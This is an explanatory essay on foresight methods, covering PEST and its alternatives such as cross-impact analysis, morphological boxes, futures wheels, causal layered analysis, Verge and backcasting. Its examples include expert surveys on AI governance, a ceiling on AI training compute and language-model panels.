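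Respondents also disagreed about whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced models (average 2.68, standard deviation 1.29). Some cared more about near-term harms, such as concentrated power and disinformation, than about long-term threats to humanity. One called the safety discourse "partly reductive" but thought it could make cooperation possible.

PEST would have been little help in finding either dispute, because both sides of each would go under the political heading. Most questions in a survey about governing a technology fall under that heading, and six of the eight statements in the table are about rules or public institutions.

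Sarma and colleagues organise disagreement over advanced AI in a similar way, around what they call cruxes, the points on which people's conclusions depend. These include whether current methods can reach human-level ability, how quickly one gain in ability might follow another, and how fast the economy would change as a result. Two forecasters with the same data can differ on any of these. A team that knows which crux divides them can ask about it directly. If it asked only about "the impact of AI", it would get two different numbers and no explanation for the difference.

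The results of a questionnaire built this way depend on who takes part. Four-fifths of Ojanen's respondents rejected continued reliance on industry self-regulation, but only one respondent in that round came from industry, so the other side of the dispute was barely represented. Focusing on disputes can also leave out subjects that nobody is arguing about. Seven of the 22 first-round respondents named unemployment and inequality among the greatest risks of AI to democracy, yet none of the later rating questions asks what governments should do about lost jobs. That may be a fair limit for a survey about regulating AI, but checking the questions against the PEST headings at the end would at least have made it a deliberate choice.

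### A limit on AI training under all four headings

Suppose a team wants to ask experts about limits on the pace at which companies train the most advanced AI models. It could write one projection for each heading:

| Heading | Projection for the end of 2030 | What the heading brings in |
|---|---|---|
| Political | The EU and the United States both enforce a legal ceiling on the computing power used to train one model | Who sets the limit, and whether rivals accept it |
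| Economic | AI companies spend less on computing power for training than in 2026, after inflation | Who loses money, and where investment goes instead |
| Social | In most EU countries, a majority of adults support slowing AI development | Whether the public will put up with slower progress |
| Technological | Training a model of a given ability takes a tenth of the computing power it took in 2026 | Whether computing power is still the right thing to limit |

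The headings are useful here because, without them, a team of lawyers might never have written the last projection and a team of engineers might have forgotten the third. But none of the four projections addresses whether the limit on computing power would work. It could slow the growth of AI's abilities, but it could also push companies to find methods that need less computing power, and then it would restrain very little. Ojanen and colleagues raise a related doubt, that rules on computing power could soon become obsolete if models become more efficient. The workshop's experts noticed the same effect in export controls, which can force the excluded country to develop its own chips.

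Separate probabilities can't settle this. Let L be the legal ceiling and T the tenfold gain in efficiency. An expert's probability for T combines two cases:

P(T) = P(L) × P(T if L) + (1 − P(L)) × P(T if not L)

Imagine two experts who both answer 30 per cent for the ceiling and 60 per cent for the gain. The first believes that a ceiling would spur efficiency, and puts the gain at 90 per cent with it and 47 per cent without. The second believes that a ceiling would starve research, and puts it at 20 per cent with the ceiling and 77 per cent without. Both sets of beliefs give 60 per cent:

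- 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.47 = 0.60
- 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.77 = 0.60

The two give identical answers on the questionnaire, although they would give a government opposite advice about how a ceiling affects research. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because decision-makers who are told that something has a 20 per cent chance of happening learn little about whether their own actions would change that chance. The team could keep its four projections and add one question asking for the probability of the efficiency gain with and without the ceiling.

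### Language models that sort the news and answer surveys

Researchers have begun to use AI for some of this work. *ORACLE* (Kharlashkin, Morooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that monitors Finnish news for a university of applied sciences. Each day it collects articles and keeps those relevant to the university. A small trained classifier gives each article one PESTEL label. Separately, the system groups articles with similar content, and a language model summarises each group. The system then groups the summaries into broader themes and compares them with those of an earlier week. A summary that closely matches an old one counts as stable, a looser match as changed, and anything below a similarity of 0.70 as new.

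In one example, an analyst following political and technological developments compares two weeks and finds new themes on EU funding for digital skills and on quantum computing policy. The system suggests adding a course on quantum fundamentals. It groups articles by content, so a group can contain articles with different labels, and the system records the mix. But grouping similar articles is different from building a causal cluster, which links factors that affect each other. A visa cap could lead to empty lecture halls, for example, yet news reports on the two might share very few words.

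Kharlashkin and colleagues publish a plan for evaluation but no results, so there are no accuracy figures for the labels. They leave multiple labels for later work, so for now an article on a carbon tax gets only one heading. The agreement test that would have suited the logistics projections would also work here, with two people and the classifier each sorting the same articles. If the two people often disagree, the problem is the headings, and a better classifier won't fix it.

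*An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used language models in place of a panel of experts to study the future of generative AI. The main themes were geopolitical tension, economic disparity, regulation and ethics. Bertolotti and Mari list avoiding panel fatigue as an advantage of this method, but warn that the models lack information from after a certain date, have built-in biases, and are sensitive to how the exercise starts.

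Such a panel can be less informative than its size suggests. If n respondents are equally reliable and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent respondents. Thirty people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 4.4 independent ones. Thirty answers from one model, each given in a different role, might have a correlation of 0.8, which would make them equivalent to about 1.2. Both correlations are assumed for illustration, but a team could estimate the second by asking the model questions with known answers in each role.

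A language model can produce ten plausible social factors for a PEST analysis as easily as two, so a long list under a heading no longer suggests that its author knew something about the subject. Bond's students wrote longer lists when they had category names but still missed just as many of their relevant objectives. A fair test would therefore compare the model's list with a master list compiled by specialists and count the topics the model missed.

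## Other ways to organise the same questions

However long a list of factors is, and whoever wrote it, a team still has to arrange it, and PEST is only one way to do so. Take a company that stores and delivers goods and is planning for 2035. Its team has written down five developments:

- Trade war: the United States, China and the EU charge one another average tariffs of more than 20 per cent.
- Pandemic: most governments close their borders for at least a month because of a new disease.
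- Automation: machines do more than half of the picking and packing in the country's warehouses.
- Labour shortage: one warehouse job in ten is vacant.
- Fuel-price shock: the price of diesel doubles within a year.

Under PEST, the trade war counts as political, the pandemic as social, automation as technological and the fuel shock as economic. The labour shortage could be economic or social. Every heading has an entry, so the list passes a coverage check, but the team still doesn't know which developments would cause or prevent others, what would follow from them, or what anyone could do about them. Other methods are better suited to those questions, though each takes more work and has gaps of its own.

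### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer, who had also worked on early Delphi studies at RAND, devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 for a promotional game for Kaiser Aluminum. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007), a review of scenario techniques, lists it among the quantitative methods Gordon and Helmer developed.

The team first defines each development precisely and estimates its probability. For each pair, it then judges how much the occurrence of one development would raise or lower the probability of the other. In the classic version, a computer simulates the future many times. In each run it picks a development at random, draws a random number to decide whether that development happens, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining ones, and repeats these steps until none is left. The share of runs in which a development happens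 is its revised probability. To test a policy, the team changes a starting figure and repeats the simulation.

In a simple example, a labour shortage has a probability of 0.3 and automation has a probability of 0.5. An expert believes a shortage would push companies to buy machines, so she puts the probability of automation at 0.8 if there is a shortage. The probability that both happen is then 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. If the two were independent, it would be 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15.

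Her overall probability for automation is still 0.5, so automation without a shortage must account for the other 0.26. The probability of no shortage is 0.7, so the probability of automation if there is no shortage is 0.26 / 0.7, or about 0.37. The table gives all four combinations, with the figures for independent developments in brackets.

| | Automation | No automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
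| Labour shortage | 24% (15%) | 6% (15%) | 30% |
| No labour shortage | 26% (35%) | 44% (35%) | 70% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Separate probabilities would hide the difference between this expert and a colleague who sees no connection, as they did for the two experts on limits to AI training. The colleague sees a 15 per cent chance of a country having too few warehouse workers and few machines, while this expert sees only a 6 per cent chance. A company deciding whether to prepare for that situation would want to know which of them is right.

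Her figures also show why organisers need to distinguish evidence from causes. If the warehouses are automated, the probability of a labour shortage is 0.24 / 0.5, or 0.48, well above the original 0.3. Automation doesn't cause shortages and probably relieves them. The probability rises because a shortage is one reason companies automate, so automated warehouses are evidence of one. Someone filling in a cross-impact matrix could reasonably enter a rise or a fall in that cell, depending on whether she thought the question was about evidence or effects.

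To test a policy, the team needs to know how one event affects another. If the expert's figures describe the effect of a shortage on automation, the team can calculate what a government training programme would do. If the programme, meant to help companies find staff, cut the probability of a shortage from 0.3 to 0.1, it would also lower the probability of automation from 0.5 to about 0.41 (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.37).

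Conditional answers can contradict the probabilities an expert has already given. The probability of B if A happens can't be lower than

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(A)

or higher than P(B) / P(A). These limits matter most for surveys like the one of German logistics executives, where many averages were high. An expert who gives two developments 70 per cent each implies that both happen at least 40 per cent of the time. If the first happens, the second must therefore have a probability of at least 57 per cent. Someone who answers 50 per cent has made a mistake in one of the three figures, and the organisers can ask which one she wants to change.

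The main drawback is the number of questions. Each of n developments can affect the n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs to assess. The company's five developments give 20, which a group could discuss in an afternoon. The 15 football projections would have given 210, and the 41 logistics projections 1,640. At a minute each, the logistics pairs would have taken more than 27 hours, and the experts had already spent two rounds on the individual probabilities.

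RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute, therefore applies the method in its foresight guide only to the driving forces considered most relevant. Eight forces would give 56 ordered pairs. The analysis can then cover only the forces selected. The logistics survey had no projection about disease, so even a matrix of all 1,640 pairs would have had no row for a pandemic.

Judging developments in pairs can also miss effects that need three at once. A trade war alone might leave plans for automation unchanged, and so might a pandemic, but the two together could stop deliveries of machines altogether. Five developments can combine in 2⁵, or 32, ways, and it takes 31 figures to give the probability of every combination. One probability for each development and one figure for each of the ten pairs provide only 15. Software fills in the rest by assumption, so a printout with a probability for every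 combination looks more precise than the judgments behind it.

### Combinations and consequences

Morphological analysis lets a team examine whole combinations without estimating probabilities. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, developed it in the 1940s and used it to look for possible jet engine designs. The team breaks a problem into parameters and lists the possible values of each in a table called a morphological box. One value for each parameter makes a candidate future. The team removes combinations that contradict themselves and picks a few very different ones from the rest.

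| Parameter in 2035 | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | Lower | About the same | Higher |
| New diseases | No major outbreak | One wave | Several waves |
| Warehouse work done by machines | Under a quarter | A quarter to a half | Over half |
| Warehouse labour | Too many applicants | Roughly balanced | One job in ten vacant |
| Diesel price | Half today's | About the same | Double |

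To fill in the first row, the team has to consider what trade barriers could do besides rise. A row with only one value would have made the gap in the logistics survey obvious. The box also shows combinations that nobody proposed, such as cheap diesel during a trade war.

Five parameters with three values each give 3⁵, or 243, combinations, which is too many to read. Teams usually shorten the list by checking values in pairs. There are ten pairs of parameters with nine pairs of values in each, so the check takes 90 judgments. Ruling out one pair of values removes 27 combinations. According to Bishop and colleagues, the French futurist Michel Godet turned the method into a computer program, MORPHOL, which helps with the counting but not with the judgments.

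Each exclusion removes so much that a mistaken one can do serious damage. A team might decide that warehouses run mostly by machines can't also have one job in ten vacant, since the machines do the work. This would delete a combination that the expert in the cross-impact example gave a 24 per cent chance. She was thinking of companies that bought machines because they couldn't find staff, and still couldn't fill the jobs that remained. The box doesn't record what happened first, so a team can easily mistake a sequence for a contradiction. Similarly, a team in 2007 that included the volume of trade as another parameter might well have ruled out growing trade alongside higher barriers, which is roughly what the world had by 2026.

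A team that cares more about consequences than combinations can draw a futures wheel, which Jerome Glenn invented in 1971. *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a guide by the British Government Office for Science, recommends at least six people and 90 minutes. The group writes one event in the centre and discusses what the world looks like once it has happened. They write its immediate effects in a ring around it, and complete that ring before adding a second for the effects of those effects. Further rings cover the longer term, up to 20 years ahead in the guide's diagram. If several groups draw wheels for the same event, they compare and combine them at the end.

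With the fuel-price shock in the centre, the first ring might include higher delivery charges, bankrupt haulage firms and slower deliveries. Slower deliveries could lead shops to keep more stock, which would require more warehouses and more people to run them. In the third ring, the team would therefore arrive at the labour shortage it had listed as a separate development.

GO-Science suggests PESTLE as an aid for the first ring. Using the headings this way is in one respect easier than sorting the five developments. The team doesn't have to classify a pandemic as either social or political, because it looks for social effects and political effects in turn. An effect could still fit two headings, but the choice matters little because nobody is counting entries.

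A housing association in one of the guide's case studies used wheels to look beyond its usual one-year view, and found unintended consequences of its planned measures. The case shows that the exercise can bring such consequences to mind, but not how many of them came true. The outer rings are particularly speculative. If each of three links in a chain has a 60 per cent chance, the chance of all three is about 22 per cent, but the wheel doesn't show that the last item is less likely than the first.

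The event in the centre also limits what the team can see. A group could trace many consequences of a doubling of the diesel price without reaching a pandemic, so the company would need a separate wheel for each of the five developments, which would take seven and a half hours in total. The arrows mostly point outwards, so it is also awkward to show loops, such as a labour shortage leading to more automation, which would then ease the shortage. The causal clusters that the Strathclyde students built on a wall could include such loops because they had no fixed centre.

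### Beliefs and everyday life

All these methods leave the descriptions of the developments unexamined. "Labour shortage", for example, is an employer's description. A warehouse worker might say that there are enough people but too few jobs worth taking at that wage. Sohail Inayatullah, a political scientist and futurist, published causal layered analysis in 1998 to examine such descriptions and the beliefs behind them. The first of its four layers, the litany, is the account given in headlines and official statistics. Below it are the systemic causes, then the worldview that makes those causes seem natural, and finally the myth or metaphor that conveys the worldview.

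For the labour shortage, the team might fill the layers as follows:

- Litany: warehouses cannot fill one job in ten.
- Systemic causes: the population is ageing, visas are scarce, rents near the depots are high, and night shifts are unpopular.
- Worldview: labour is a cost, and a good manager keeps it as low as possible.
- Metaphor: workers are spare parts that a company orders when it needs them.

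After working down through the layers, the team chooses a different metaphor and works back up. If a warehouse is a crew instead of a machine with spare parts, experience is worth paying for, and at the systemic level the team asks about training and why people leave. The new litany might be a headline about how long employees stay. A team filling in PEST could have found all the systemic causes listed, but would have had little reason to question the word "shortage".

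This comes closer than the V in STEEPV to what Richard Slaughter wanted when he complained that scanners overlook people's inner world. But another group could propose a different metaphor, and there is no obvious way to test which group is right. The method also examines one issue at a time in depth, and its results are hard to put on a questionnaire. An expert can judge whether one job in ten will be vacant, but can't sensibly assign a probability to "workers are spare parts". The team would first have to turn the metaphor into something observable, such as how long the average warehouse employee will stay in the job in 2035.

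Analysts can also apply causal layered analysis to a finished report. *Deconstructing the causal layers within NATO* (2026) uses it to look for layers of meaning in NATO's Strategic Foresight Analyses, which describe trends over twenty years. The reports sort these trends into political, human, technological, economic and environmental spheres, a scheme close to STEEP. The analysis keeps these spheres and adds layers that run across them, so one worldview may underlie both a political trend and an economic one.

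The Verge framework, which the futurists Richard Lum and Michele Bowman developed in the early 2000s, replaces the PEST headings with six domains that describe what people do, whatever part of society the change comes from. A team considers each development under all six domains and writes down what would be different. The table gives one question for each domain, drawn from the company's list.

| Domain | What it covers | A question about the five developments |
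|---|---|---|
| Define | Ideas and beliefs people use to understand the world | Would people still see warehouse work as unskilled if most of it meant supervising machines? |
| Relate | Families, organisations and other ways of living together | Which towns would lose their largest employer, and who would leave? |
| Connect | Technologies and practices that link people, places and things | Which routes would stay open if a trade war and border closures came together? |
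| Create | How people make goods, services and knowledge | Would manufacturers move closer to their customers if diesel doubled in price? |
| Consume | How people obtain and use what others make | Would households accept waiting a week for a parcel? |
| Destroy | How value is lost, and why people destroy it | Who would profit from smuggling, and which buildings would become worthless? |

PEST has no counterpart to the last domain. Its headings name areas of society, so the team has to think of loss or sabotage within them unprompted. Verge could also suit subjects that fall almost entirely under one PEST heading. Warehouse automation, for example, is technological but would change something in all six domains.

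Verge is still a category scheme, so switching to it doesn't remove the problems of using categories. A smuggling network, for example, fits three domains because it connects people, creates a service and destroys tax revenue. The six domains have 15 possible borders between them, the same number as PESTLE. If a survey asked experts to divide 100 per cent among the domains, their answers would probably drift towards equal shares of about 17 per cent, as they do with other partitions. The names are also less familiar than PEST's. A company can look up economic statistics or hire a technology expert, but ministries don't publish figures for a domain such as "define".

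### Working backward

In backcasting, the team starts with a future it wants and works back to the present, whereas the methods above start from the present. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins proposed the approach for energy policy in the 1970s, and the Canadian researcher John Robinson named it in 1982. GO-Science divides it into seven steps. Participants describe the preferred future, compare it with the present, build a timeline back from one to the other, and identify the events that must occur. They mark each event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control. They then decide what to do about the events they control and how to influence the rest, and write an action plan.

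The company might want its goods to arrive on time in 2035, with vehicles that hardly depend on diesel and nobody lifting heavy boxes. That would require electric lorries in use by about 2032, charging points by 2030 and a decision about the depots well before then. The company controls the depots, but it has only partial control over the electricity network and none over tariffs on imported vehicles. Three of the five developments become problems to overcome, while automation becomes part of the goal. People would consider a pandemic only if it threatened one of the dates.

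This exercise also uses PESTLE to check that the comparison between present and future covers every area. The full version takes 8 to 16 people four to five hours over two workshops. A 90-minute version seems particularly good for a group new to the subject. Half the participants build a timeline forward from today and the other half build one back from the preferred future. Neither half looks at the other's timeline until both have finished, and the differences show where someone has skipped a necessary decision.

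A team can also work backward from futures it doesn't want. *Enhancing horizon scanning by utilizing pre-developed scenarios* (Rowe, Wright and Derbyshire, 2017), co-written by the PEST critic George Wright, proposes using finished scenarios to decide what to look for in the news. For each scenario, scanners list the weak signals that should already be visible if that future were on its way, then search for them. A weak signal is an ambiguous and apparently unimportant development that may turn out to matter a great deal. For a future with a trade war and a labour shortage, scanners might look for ministries drafting rules on emergency stocks or fewer people applying for lorry licences.

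The proposal addresses a real weakness in open-ended scanning, which critics describe as unsystematic and likely to overwhelm an organisation with information. A list of signals shows scanners where to spend their time, but it could also narrow their view. Rowe and colleagues themselves report critics' warnings that scenarios can leave managers waiting for the events they have already imagined. Recent experience also influences which futures a team imagines. As a remedy, Rowe and colleagues propose a deliberately wide range of scenarios, good and bad.

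A wide range of signals helps only if they are more likely in some scenarios than in others. Suppose the team considers two scenarios equally likely, and a signal has a 60 per cent probability of appearing in the first and 50 per cent in the second. Seeing it raises the first scenario's probability only from 50 to 55 per cent. If the signal had a 10 per cent probability in the second scenario, seeing it would raise the first's probability to 86 per cent. An order for warehouse machines is weak evidence, because companies may buy them when staff are scarce or when business is booming.

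Some futures give no advance signs, and Rowe and colleagues call these the most profound source of uncertainty. For example, nobody scanning the news can find a new virus before it infects anyone. A team working back from a pandemic scenario could still check how many suppliers depend on one region, which would indicate how much harm a pandemic would do but not whether one is coming.

### Where official guides put the category list

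Official guides combine several of these methods, including a category list. The list's place in the sequence determines whether people have the headings in mind when they first come up with ideas.

| Guide or process | What comes before the list | What the list is for | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | In some sequences, a Delphi survey or interviews | PESTLE labels news items and helps people find and check drivers | A map of importance and certainty, then often scenarios |
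| RIVM | A map of variables and their relationships | DESTEP structures the search for driving forces | Ranking, clustering by dependence, then scenarios |
| NATO's Strategic Foresight Analyses | Nothing, since the process begins with a list | PMESII structures the first look at the environment | Trends and challenges in five other spheres |

GO-Science's Delphi survey has no headings. The organisers send 12 to 16 experts one open question and ask each for about ten ideas. They group similar answers, have the experts choose the ten most important, and send back roughly the top 40 per cent for a more detailed assessment. In GO-Science's most thorough sequence, this survey comes first and PESTLE appears only in the next stage, when people scan the news and other sources for signs of change. By contrast, the logistics and football researchers used PEST before their experts saw a questionnaire.

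The open question lets experts answer without being influenced by somebody else's categories, which is a sensible way to make a first attempt, judging by Bond and colleagues' experiments. But the survey can miss issues that all the experts overlook, and the vote that follows could remove an unusual idea that only one expert had. GO-Science advises organisers not to limit the write-up to the highest-scoring issues, but this can't recover ideas that nobody mentioned.

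During scanning, each article gets a PESTLE label, and the organisers count the labels to make sure they aren't collecting too much about one area, such as technology. Ten scanners who each write one page a week would have 60 pages after six weeks, enough for the count to be useful. For the analysis, GO-Science often finds it more interesting to group the pages by themes that emerge from them than by PESTLE category.

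Later, at the driver workshop, participants may each concentrate on one or two PESTLE categories. GO-Science prefers drivers that state a direction, such as "Sustained economic growth in China" rather than "The Economy". Stating a direction makes the driver clearer, but also one-sided, like the logistics projection on trade barriers. The scenario exercise partly corrects this, because participants set out two opposite outcomes for each uncertain driver.

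They then choose two independent drivers as the axes of a chart whose four corners are the scenarios. GO-Science gives technological versus social changes as an example of a suitable pair. But drivers under different headings aren't necessarily independent. Automation is technological and a labour shortage caused by an ageing workforce is social, yet the two were closely linked in the cross-impact example, where the combination of a shortage and little automation had only a 6 per cent chance. An improbable scenario can still be useful, but the team should know when one of its four is unlikely.

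RIVM's order of steps makes that mistake less likely. The team first maps the variables in its subject and how they affect one another. One template RIVM recommends traces a chain from driving forces to pressures on a system, then to the system's state, the resulting impacts and people's responses. The team then searches for trends under DESTEP's headings: demographic, economic, social-cultural, technological, environmental and political-institutional. The company's team would have drawn an arrow from labour shortage to automation before it filed them under separate headings. Later it could use cross-impact analysis on the most important forces.

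RIVM also leaves values off the list. It treats disagreement about what people want and ignorance of what will happen as different kinds of uncertainty, and recommends dealing with them separately. Whether warehouses should be automated would therefore be handled separately from whether they will be by 2035. STEEPV would instead put beliefs about automation under a heading beside the forecast.

If a search starts from a map, the map's gaps may carry over into the search. If nobody drew disease on a map of warehousing, someone scanning who finds a report on bird flu has nothing on the map to connect it to and may discard it. A large group can draw a fuller map, but RIVM warns that this takes substantial time and that the result represents what the group knows. DESTEP is useful here because its categories come from outside the map. A team that found something under "demographic" with no place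 on the map would have a reason to redraw the map.

NATO's process begins with PMESII, a military scheme for political, military, economic, social, information and infrastructure conditions, and then identifies trends in the five spheres that *Deconstructing the causal layers within NATO* later examines. None of the five is specifically for infrastructure, so an attack on ports, which clearly fits PMESII's infrastructure category, could end up under political, technological or economic.

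The Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies (CIFS) arranges its toolkit in roughly the same order as most of these processes. It starts with scanning and mapping drivers, then moves to the futures wheel and cross-impact analysis under the title "Dynamics of change". Scenarios and causal layered analysis follow, with backcasting near the end. The guides may agree on this order because practitioners learned the same lesson from experience, or because they copied one another.

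### How the methods compare

Bishop and colleagues describe 23 scenario techniques in eight groups and comment on the strengths and weaknesses of each, drawing on the literature and on thirty years of teaching at the University of Houston. They regret that one technique, the chart with two axes, has become so dominant that most practitioners don't know it is one among many. This is a useful warning, because a technique's popularity doesn't prove its quality. But they reviewed descriptions of the techniques and did not test them by having several groups work on the same problem with different ones. RIVM also says it is hard to argue which method of building scenarios would be best. It concentrates on scenarios built from the most important and uncertain forces, without claiming to have shown that these work better.

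GO-Science's case studies don't show whether one method works better than another either. The mineral industry's trade association found new priorities by backcasting, and the Food Standards Agency used a Delphi survey to focus two years of research, but neither case had a second group working on the same question with another method. The controlled experiments on category names didn't test these methods against each other. They compared lists written with and without headings, and no participants drew a wheel or filled in a matrix.

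Any comparison would also depend on how the researchers scored the results. After 90 minutes, a group using a futures wheel would probably have the most consequences, and a group using a morphological box the most combinations. The cross-impact group might have only 20 judgments, but those could change how much the company spends on machines. Time also complicates the comparison, since five futures wheels take as long as three or four driver workshops. If researchers gave every group the same number of hours, they would learn which method produces something useful fastest, but a company that will work for months on its plan for 2035 might still do better with a slower one.
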